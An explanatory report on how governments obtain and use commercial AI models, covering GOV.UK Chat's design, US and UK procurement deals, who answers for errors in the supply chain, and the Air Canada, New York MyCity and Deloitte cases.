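# Government Use of Commercial AI Models: Accountability, Data Handling and Public Oversight

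## How a public service runs on a commercial model

Public agencies in many countries now pay for access to AI models built and owned by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and use them to run public services and staff tools. A parent who asks a government app about childcare, or an official who asks for a summary of a long report, may therefore be reading text that a company's model produced under a government's name.

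Such an arrangement usually relies on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can support many different services. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which produce text. A user or a program sends the model a prompt, which is all the text it receives for one task (standing instructions, background material and the question itself), and the model returns a reply. The reply depends on the model's training, which the maker finished beforehand, and on the prompt, which the customer can rewrite at any time.

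The model developer is the company that trains and owns the model. The cloud host is the company whose computers run the model for the agency, and it may also be the developer. An integrator is a contractor that builds a product or service for the agency on top of someone else's model. The agency is the public body that uses the model or offers the service, and "vendor" means any company in the chain that sells to the agency.

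Agencies rent AI models largely because running a big one takes a lot of specialised hardware. The UK Ministry of Justice's *ADR-006 AWS Bedrock* records that the ministry's own platform lacked the resources, so it would offer its users Amazon Bedrock instead. Bedrock is a cloud service that gives customers access to models from Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and others through a single connection, as the UK environment department explains in Defra's *AWS Bedrock*. The customer sends text and receives text back, but does not normally receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, so its staff cannot inspect the model's workings or repair faults inside it. Bedrock does let customers fine-tune some models (give a private copy extra training), and some developers publish their models' weights, which an agency with enough computers could run itself. But agencies usually buy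 a continuing service. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports that officials told it they acquire AI this way, with the vendor supplying capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis.

### One question, from the phone and back

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public assistant, is a useful example because the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, has published much of the design. Work began in 2023 using the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). The fullest description of the system is *GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, October 2025), a transparency record, which is a published entry describing an algorithmic tool. At that time, the chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was in a four-week test with at most 2,000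 users. GDS opened it to users of the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and still called it experimental that August (GDS, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

That post shows a sample question on the screen: "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?" To ask it, a parent signs in through One Login, the government's account system, and opts in to the chatbot, according to the press notice *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026). The parent sees three introductory screens, which contain a description of the tool's purpose, a warning that AI makes mistakes, and a description of how conversation data is used. GDS controls all of these steps. It writes both the app and the chat application that receives the question, although the chat application runs on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

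Before any model receives the question, the application checks it for personal details. It uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match text in a particular format. For example, an @ sign inside an unbroken string suggests an email address, and sixteen digits in a row suggest a payment card number. If any pattern matches, the application rejects the question and tells the user why. The Government Digital Service (GDS) sets these patterns and can change them at any time. They cannot reliably detect names or diagnoses, which have no fixed format, and GDS accepts that some personal data may reach the model. It expects a later check to keep such data out of the answer.

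Early in the process, one call to Claude checks whether the parent's question is a jailbreak, an attempt to get the model to ignore its instructions. Another sorts the question by intent: a greeting, a request for advice (which the tool does not attempt to give), or something that government guidance can answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), explains that the team defines a set of response strategies and lets Anthropic's model choose among them, rather than imposing a fixed decision path.

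GOV.UK Chat then searches for relevant guidance. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which software finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, so that the model can compose its reply from supplied text without having to rely on what it learned in training. GDS prepares the passages in advance. From the website's more than 700,000 pages, it filters out unsuitable content and document types likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000. (GDS gave the figure as 80,000 pages of guidance at the launch in May 2026.) It then splits those pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. Titan, an embedding model made by Amazon, converts each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The parent's question is converted in the same way, and the search index returns the chunks with the closest numbers. A question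 about having a baby can therefore turn up a passage on maternity pay even if the two share almost no words.

Government and Amazon each control part of this step. Government publishers write the pages, and the index adds each new or updated page as it appears. GDS decides which pages are eligible and reorders the results with its own weights, which favour current and relevant kinds of document. But the underlying measure of similarity comes from Amazon's model. GDS chose that model after testing several and did not train it.

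The application now assembles the main prompt from the question, the retrieved chunks with their headings, and GDS's standing instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance, keep to the house style and cite the pages used. It sends this to Claude, which runs on Amazon's machines inside GDS's own AWS account. Anthropic trained the model, Amazon operates it, and GDS decides what goes into the prompt. GDS has the least control at this stage. GDS describes asking the model to ignore its earlier training data, and a customer can only ask, because no setting removes the training. The public guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), makes a stronger claim, that the tool "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions". This is accurate for the material GDS supplies, but it is only an aim for the answers the model writes. The same page warns of hallucinations, meaning false information that a model presents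 with confidence.

Before the parent sees a draft answer, the application calls a language model again, giving it the draft and a numbered list of rules. The model returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks. The team's technical page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the check should catch. GDS added this check after testers acting as attackers exposed problems. According to the decision note *Output guardrails* (2024), the team did not believe better prompts could solve them. GDS writes the rules and publishes the application's code, but it keeps some configuration, including the rules file, in a private repository.

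The transparency record lists only one language model, Claude, so the same model appears to do both the writing and the checking, under different instructions. This is a weakness of the design because a blind spot in the model could affect both passes, although the second pass can still catch many errors. The Government Digital Service concedes that no application of this kind is completely foolproof.

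The reply then appears on the user's phone with links to its source pages, and no official reads it first. In the transparency record's section on human review, GDS describes the user following the links and verifying the answer.

GDS does control the choice of model. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that GDS had considered models from multiple suppliers and had tested OpenAI's before Claude (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). GDS can therefore replace the model, and it can reword every instruction around it. It does not train or alter the model, but it monitors changes by the supplier that might affect the service.

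### Ready-made tools and models inside other products

GDS built nearly everything around the model. Many agencies instead buy a finished chat product for their staff: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, or the product described in Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available*. The vendor writes the standing instructions, designs the filters and decides when to update them. The agency decides who gets an account, what staff may paste into it, and how to use whatever settings the vendor offers. It has less control over the software than GDS has, but the model's text normally goes through an official, who can discard a bad draft before it reaches the public.

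Agencies sometimes acquire an AI model as part of other software. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, bought software to track building and equipment maintenance that came with a customer-service chatbot. GSA officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that GSA had not required it. In GAO's view, buying AI this way brings upgrades quickly, but a contract without terms for AI raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

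Press reports cited in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describe the US Defense Department's use of Claude through a contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company. A company in Palantir's position, known as an integrator, typically writes the prompts and connects the model to the customer's data. The agency deals with the integrator and may have no direct agreement with the model's developer for that product.

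### How much governments use these models

Few people have used GOV.UK Chat so far. According to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions between 26 March and 14 May 2026, while GDS did nothing to publicise it. The app had 563,000 registered users that May, so only a little over 1% had tried the chatbot. The United States has since introduced a counterpart, America.gov, which uses Google's AI to answer questions from more than 29,000 official sources. It only gives information for now, but *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports plans for forms, applications and renewals from 2027.

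The US government's 2025 inventory, published in April 2026 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, lists 3,611 uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, from 1,757 the year before, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings put it at about 70%, which implies a 2024 total of around 2,130. Part of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in what it did.

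The total is also a poor measure of reliance on commercial language models. It covers AI of every kind, including projects that agencies have not started to use or have already retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted. The total also leaves out many uses, partly because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), other agencies may declare common commercial uses in bulk, outside the individual entries, unless a use is "high-impact" (broadly, one where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects). The bulk list includes typical chatbot tasks such as drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code.

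A remark by Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, is probably the better guide to everyday use. He said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) compared inventories from 11 agencies and found that uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In the 2025 inventory, GovExec found 102 entries running on Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude, though the administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software.

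Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of fully deployed uses, while projects not yet deployed were split roughly evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Both figures cover only the minority of entries, about 1,600, that include any details of who developed the system.

### Who has to answer, and to whom

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, someone who causes an error, and even regrets it, is accountable only if they owe an account to a particular forum.

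GOV.UK Chat could give the new parent a wrong deadline for a claim for several reasons. The department responsible may have left an old date on its page. GDS's weights may have ranked the right passage too low, or Amazon's embedding model may have missed it. Claude may have added a date from its training, and the rule that should have caught the mistake may have been badly worded or misapplied. GDS keeps the question and the answer, so it can rule out some of these causes, but it cannot look inside Claude to find out why it gave that date. Anthropic could study the model, but it did not write the prompt or choose the passages. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, because each participant can truthfully say that it controlled only part of the process.

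Some lines of responsibility are nevertheless clear. GDS names its Director of Products and Services as the tool's senior responsible owner. Its privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, identifies the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as data controller, the body that determines how and why personal data may be processed. Parliament can question that department's ministers. These arrangements make public bodies answerable to public forums, but the companies are a step further removed. The government is a customer of Anthropic and Amazon, and the parent has no contract with either company for this service.

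A longer supply chain makes it harder for an agency to get answers to even basic questions about its service. When an integrator supplies the product, the agency may have to ask the integrator which model produced a sentence, and the integrator may have to ask the developer whether that model has changed.

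## How agencies obtain the models

The agreement an agency signs largely determines how many companies stand between it and the model, and what it can demand of each. Some governments start with a statement of intent that involves no purchase. Others order from a catalogue, pay a dollar for a year's trial, or sign a research agreement outside the normal purchasing rules.

### Memoranda of understanding

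A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent to cooperate. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides to little more than exploring how AI could improve people's access to government information and services online. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers more ground, including possible work in justice, defence and education technology. Under their closing terms, both memoranda are voluntary, have no legal force and do not prejudice future procurement decisions. The Australian Government (2026) has since signed a memorandum with Anthropic.

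Companies do not compete for a memorandum, because formally no contract is being awarded. DSIT published both texts in full, but they contain no price, performance standard or enforceable rule on data. In practice, a memorandum could still give one company a head start, because its staff learn what a department wants before the department invites bids.

An assistant for British job seekers shows how a memorandum can lead to a project. In August 2025, six months after the Anthropic memorandum, DSIT invited bids to help build and pilot an "agentic" companion for the GOV.UK app, one that can guide a user through a process as well as answer questions. It would start with people entering or re-entering work. The notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), describes an open competition with 25 days to bid and an estimated value of £0. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected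 it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, beginning with job seekers. The company presented this as building on the memorandum and did not mention a tender. The notice and the announcement very probably concern the same project, since they share the same first users and "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method, although neither refers to the other.

Rivals may have had a chance to bid, but on terms that few could accept. The contract's value of £0 suggests that the winner would work without a fee for a year, and possibly eighteen months. DSIT nevertheless marked the contract as suitable for small firms and charities, which is hard to reconcile with that much unpaid work. The government still had other costs. A notice on the UK's contracts database, Contracts Finder (2026), records £99,000 for about two months of cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative". The notice appeared the day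 after the work was due to start.

Anthropic said its engineers would work beside civil servants so that the government could eventually maintain the system without the company. Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, reported in January that use would be optional and that the pilot would begin later in 2026. As of early December, neither DSIT nor Anthropic appears to have announced a launch or published results. The initial term in the tender ended on 1 October, with a possible extension to April 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) announced what looks like a separate project, in which government engineers plan to build AI job-guidance tools with the Liverpool City Region.

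### Schedules, resellers and cloud accounts

An American agency can often avoid running a full competition by ordering under a contract that the General Services Administration (GSA) has already negotiated. GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue of products and services from approved vendors at agreed prices. In August 2025, GSA announced that it had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule.

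The developer may not be a party to the schedule contract. ChatGPT and Claude were added to the schedule through Carahsoft, a reseller whose contract with GSA also covers products from more than 300 other companies. An agency that orders ChatGPT this way contracts with Carahsoft, which deals with OpenAI. British agencies use resellers too. GDS agreed to pay the reseller Softcat £700,000 for six months of AI coding assistants, according to Contracts Finder (2026), and GDS's public description of the purchase does not name a model developer.

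When an agency obtains a model through a cloud account, the purchase can be very hard to see in public records. GSA advises agencies that they might already have access to AI through their existing tools or cloud platforms, and the Ministry of Justice uses a model through Amazon Bedrock. Any competition may have taken place years earlier, when the agency was choosing a cloud company rather than a language model. A published notice of the cloud contract will not necessarily show which models the agency now uses.

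An agency that orders under an existing contract tends to lose the chance to write its own terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. Its officials told GAO that a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they used an existing one. They then found that they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the tool. FEMA has since retired the tool.

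### The one-dollar offers

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a strategy of negotiating technology purchases once for the whole government. That August GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year. Six days later came GSA (2025) with Claude for all three branches of government, also for "a nominal fee of $1", and Google then offered Gemini at 47 cents. (FedScoop's reporters have since described the Claude price as $1 per user.)

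The legal step behind the ChatGPT offer was small. Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells generative AI, challenged the offer at GAO, which also hears disputes over federal contract awards. It argued that a $1 unlimited licence departed from commercial practice and risked locking agencies in, and that ChatGPT Enterprise did not meet federal security requirements. GSA replied that it had only changed the price list in Carahsoft's existing contract. GAO dismissed the complaint in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) because it does not review how an agency manages a contract it has already awarded. It makes an exception for changes beyond the original contract's scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder can invoke it. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, so it counted as a supplier and could not use the exception. GAO dismissed its challenge to the Claude offer on the same day for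 the same reasons.

GAO therefore never decided whether the price was lawful or the products secure enough. Ask Sage raised much the same objections to the Google deal, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). GSA could make a product available to every federal agency at a price few competitors could match, yet a competitor selling through the same reseller could not get GAO to consider its objections.

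GSA publicised the opening prices widely, but agencies had much less information about what would happen after the offers ended. A month before the three offers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, *OneGov AI deals are ending* (FedScoop, 2026) found only partial renewal terms on Carahsoft's website. Gemini customers would have to renew at an unstated price per user. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and their price would depend on the number of users. The website gave only an expiry date for Claude.

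OpenAI settled first. Its new agreement charges by the token, the small unit of text (often a word or part of one) that developers use to measure how much a model reads and writes. Anthropic got a one-month extension, which Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported in September, and then also moved to charging by use. It did so even though the administration had earlier told agencies to stop using its software and the company was still in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Google has kept its 47-cent price through two extensions. The current terms appear on GSA's *Buy SI*, a page named after "super intelligence", the label GSA now uses for AI:

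| Product | Price on 25 November 2026 | Offer ends | Who may buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | All levels of government |
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | All levels of government |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government Teams (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
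| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Neither of the token deals requires a minimum purchase. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month. For an agency with 10,000 users, the fee would come to $1.8 million a year. Anthropic's *Partnerships* states that the company's discount extends to its programming interface. The discount can therefore also lower the cost of services that agencies build themselves.

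What agencies pay now depends on how much their staff use the tools. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the analyst firm Gartner's view that such costs are hard to predict, partly because vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. An analyst at another firm, Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can run up much of the total. GSA officials, however, told GAO that they wanted usage pricing for USAi, the agency's own platform offering several companies' models, because most employees would use it lightly and licences for everyone would cost more. Usage pricing may be cheaper on average and still be hard to budget for. USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began to charge for it, according to Will (2026) in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

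GSA (2026) describes OpenAI's new terms as "stable, discounted pricing", but it announced a percentage discount, not a price per token. Unless the contract also fixes the list price, agencies would pay more if OpenAI raised it.

### Other transaction agreements

The US Defense Department can also use an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress allows for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, the production that follows. These agreements are generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for ordinary federal contracts. In July 2025 the department made separate agreements of this kind with four AI companies, each capped at $200 million. Briefly's *GSA adds global AI providers to the schedule* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department has not promised to pay the full amounts, so the combined $800 million is a poor guide to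 spending.

These agreements are attractive because they are flexible. According to GAO, companies new to government work often worry about their intellectual property, slow awards and having to set up special accounting systems, and the agreements let both sides negotiate around these obstacles. US law still requires the Pentagon to use competition as far as practicable, and it at least avoided depending on one developer by signing with four.

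Under these agreements, the Pentagon gives up the protections of the ordinary procurement rules and has to negotiate any that it wants. GAO had previously found that they risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. The companies' names and the agreements' dollar ceilings are public, but they don't show what a company must deliver or disclose. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" and argues that the problem goes well beyond this type of agreement. She considers it a more consequential failure that the government cannot secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial routes.

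### What GAO found when it looked at purchases

In its April 2026 study, GAO examined the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), and GSA. It looked closely at 13 acquisitions, all outside Commerce, and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them, dated from September 2018 to February 2025. Only four of the 13 involved generative AI. The others included airport face matching and software that detects seizures. GAO looked less closely at OneGov and the Pentagon's four agreements, which came later, so the study is better evidence about how agencies buy AI in general than about the one-dollar offers.

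Officials often described having to choose between speed and control. VA leaders said that an ordinary contract could take two years to award, by which time agencies were no longer buying innovation. Haste caused different problems at Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Officials then could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, because the contracts did not specify what was due. They wrote tighter requirements into later contracts and tested several vendors with small contracts before committing to larger ones.

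Agencies also struggled to judge prices. The Army turned down a proposal for targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees across the fleet. GAO thought that buying AI as a continuing service was often preferable to buying it as a product, but that it was too soon to tell which approaches would work best in which circumstances.

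The White House budget office had told agencies to use an online repository built by GSA to share what they learned. The study's main finding was that the four agencies with purchases in the sample were not systematically collecting any lessons to share. Officials said their departments' policies did not require it. VA, for example, retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. VA did not record the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. Officials at all five agencies said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that the four agencies change their policies, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to make the change by July 2026.

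### Are the cheap deals good value?

GSA's first argument for the OneGov offers is that they let agencies try AI tools. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. That seems sensible when the market changes so fast. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, a search engine that Google later overtook. Agencies also took up the offers quickly. By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, though fewer may use them.

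Stanton also argued that when each agency buys separately, the government duplicates purchases, accepts differing terms and loses bargaining power. The trial year could also help the government negotiate renewals. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to bring usage and cost figures so that both sides could discuss a price based on facts. GSA credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, but does not explain the calculation in its announcement. If it counted licences that agencies would never have bought at full price, the real saving is smaller.

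Tillipman thinks the discounts take away the government's leverage. As FedScoop reports, she points out that federal purchasing rules already warn about sellers who bid below cost to win a contract and recover the money later. A one-dollar price makes a deal look safe, but the running costs and dependence on the supplier come later. By then staff have built their work around the tool, and the cost of switching suppliers makes any threat to leave less credible. Only a company that can afford to lose money can make such an offer. However, five developers now compete for agencies' orders. Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that GSA has also signed a direct OneGov contract with (US)AI, a small Maryland firm unconnected with GSA's own USAi platform.

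The 2026 renewals are a first test of these arguments, and the result is mixed. Discounts of 40% and 50% for more than two years, with no minimum spend, are better than Tillipman's warning might have led agencies to expect. But agencies had little time to plan. GSA announced the OpenAI terms about three weeks before the old offer ended, and the Anthropic terms four days before. Google's offer lapsed on a Sunday, and the extension appeared on GSA's website the following Tuesday (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA would probably have negotiated from a stronger position if it had fixed the later prices in 2025, when the companies were competing to enter the federal market and few officials relied on their products. The Google, xAI and Perplexity offers all expire by the end of March 2027, and agencies that use them do not yet have published prices for the period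 after that.

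## Who answers when the service gets it wrong

When the law requires an agency to decide who receives a benefit, the agency can pay others to help, but it stays legally responsible for the decision. Legislatures can make exceptions, but even these tend to leave responsibility with the original agency or minister. For example, Britain's Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers authorise a contractor to carry out some of their functions, but for most purposes the law treats the contractor's acts as the minister's own.

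A New York State regulation makes the local social services district "solely responsible" for deciding who is eligible for services, but it leaves room for argument about how much software may help. New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation, which runs the MyCity portal where parents apply for childcare assistance, cited the regulation as a reason for not having the form check an applicant's income or the child's age. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) accepted that the software could not make the final decision or stop anyone from applying, but found nothing to prevent a check that warned applicants and staff of a likely problem. About 46% of the 140,760 applications had turned out to be ineligible.

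An agency and its suppliers can agree on who bears the cost of a mistake. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work as documented, and the customer can claim if that promise is broken. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular kind of event, often a claim by an outsider. A liability cap limits how much one party may have to pay the other. These terms move money between the parties but do not change what the agency owes the public, so an agency that recovers its whole loss from a supplier still has to answer for the decision.

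AI companies' standard terms typically offer customers little protection against wrong answers. The companies disclaim any promise that outputs are accurate, and the indemnities they advertise mainly concern copyright. They often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, an agency that bought a product for $1 could recover at most $1. A large customer can negotiate better terms, but it has less bargaining power when it pays almost nothing.

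### A wrong deadline, traced through the chain

Suppose an agency's benefits assistant tells a claimant she has 60 days to apply, when the law allows 30. She applies on day 45, the agency rejects the claim as late, and she loses $2,000. An integrator built the assistant on a developer's model, which runs on a cloud host's machines.

The agency owes her a lawful decision on her claim, and it may well have made one, because she did apply late. The mistake was in the advice. An agency is responsible for its decisions, but it does not automatically have to compensate people for bad advice, and in the United States she would probably struggle to get compensation.

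The US Supreme Court considered a very similar error by human staff in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date rule, he relied on it, and he lost six months of payments. The Court held that the staff's error could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow. Suing for damages would also be difficult. The federal government can be sued only if it consents, and the statute that permits most negligence claims against it excludes those arising from misrepresentation. State and local rules vary. Britain abolished the Crown's general immunity from such claims in 1947, but the claimant would still have to persuade a court that the department owed her a duty of care when it gave the advice. In either country, she might do better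 to ask the agency to accept the late claim, or to appeal.

The integrator's duties are mainly to the agency, under their contract. If the contract called for an assistant that answers from current official guidance, the agency may have a claim. But one wrong date will not prove a breach if the integrator promised only reasonable skill, or 95% accuracy. The agency also needs good records of what the integrator promised and delivered, and it may not have them. The New York City Comptroller found that the technology office had paid one consultancy $2.5 million to plan MyCity but could not produce evidence that the firm had delivered the roadmap, detailed plans or cost estimates that its contracts required.

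The cloud host promised a secure and reliably available service, and it provided one. The developer promised access to a model under terms that probably warned of errors, and its contract is often with the host or the integrator rather than the agency. The claimant has no contract with any of these companies. She could sue one of them for negligence, but common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties are strangers, and the company would point to the warning on her screen.

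All three companies may therefore have kept their promises even though the claimant lost $2,000. If the agency compensates her, the sum is too small to justify a dispute with the integrator. If the assistant gave the same wrong date to 5,000 people, the loss would be $10 million, and a liability cap of one year's fees could leave the agency paying most of it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A private company has a harder time avoiding payment when its chatbot gives bad advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after a grandmother's death, brought a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to Air Canada's chatbot, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but the same answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel.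 Air Canada refused a refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline also had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. This reasoning is awkward for public bodies that tell users to check a chatbot's answers by following the links, as GOV.UK Chat does. A prominent warning might still have changed the result, because Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to rely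 on the answer.

The ruling has limited value as a precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. The tribunal also never decided whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on terms in its tariff (its published conditions) without giving the tribunal a copy.

The Moffatt case is good evidence that an organisation cannot blame its chatbot as if it were a separate party, but much weaker evidence that a government would have to pay. The main reason is that the tribunal based the duty of care on the "commercial relationship" between a service provider and a consumer, and someone asking an agency about a benefit is not obviously a consumer in that sense. Moffatt also won on negligent misrepresentation, the kind of claim that US federal law excludes.

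### New York's MyCity chatbot

In March 2024 Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case while praising the city's chatbot. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, in a recording described in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Kim seems to have meant that the city could not risk losing people's trust even once. By the end of that month, reporters had published a series of the chatbot's errors.

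The city had launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. When reporters from the news organisations The Markup and The City tested it, the chatbot answered that employers could take workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash, and that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in the city, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. A business owner who followed this advice could have harmed a worker or tenant and faced a penalty.

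The city's technology office defended the chatbot by telling Engadget (2024) that the site clearly marked it as a beta, or test version, and encouraged users to check its answers against the links. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems and left the chatbot online. After the first reports, the city added a more prominent notice telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

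The disclaimers may have reduced the city's legal risk, but they did not make the tool much safer to rely on. It was meant to save owners from searching through official pages, and checking every answer would have required much of that work anyway. In 2025, officials told the city's auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

By then the city was claiming accuracy above 95%. The New York City Comptroller found that the office had based that rate on the number of prompts recorded, not the number of questions asked. Using questions asked, the auditors put accuracy in August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%, so roughly one question in 14 to one in 7 did not get an accurate answer. The auditors also got inconsistent replies when they repeated questions, and found that typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result.

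The user ratings are less informative. In July and August 2025, 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer were unhappy with it, but users had asked more than 2,200 questions, and dissatisfied people are probably more likely to leave a rating. The city preferred to count complaints as a share of all responses, about 2.25%, but this treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a $12 billion budget gap and named the chatbot as a possible saving. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost about half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. Journalists, auditors and a new mayor eventually held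 the city to account, but the chatbot stayed online for nearly two years after the first reports of illegal advice.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

An agency is more likely to get money back when it has bought a finished piece of work and the errors are easy to prove. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties for job seekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In August 2025 an academic noticed that the published report cited books and articles that did not exist. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

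The department had agreed to one use of AI, analysing computer code on the department's own cloud account with a tool based on ChatGPT. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte disclosed that its staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations.

Deloitte also wrote that it had told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this. In correspondence the department released, she wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI, and she asked the firm to correct the record. She also demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, arguing that the payment depended on the report meeting professional standards.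 Deloitte repaid it, corrected the report and stood by the findings.

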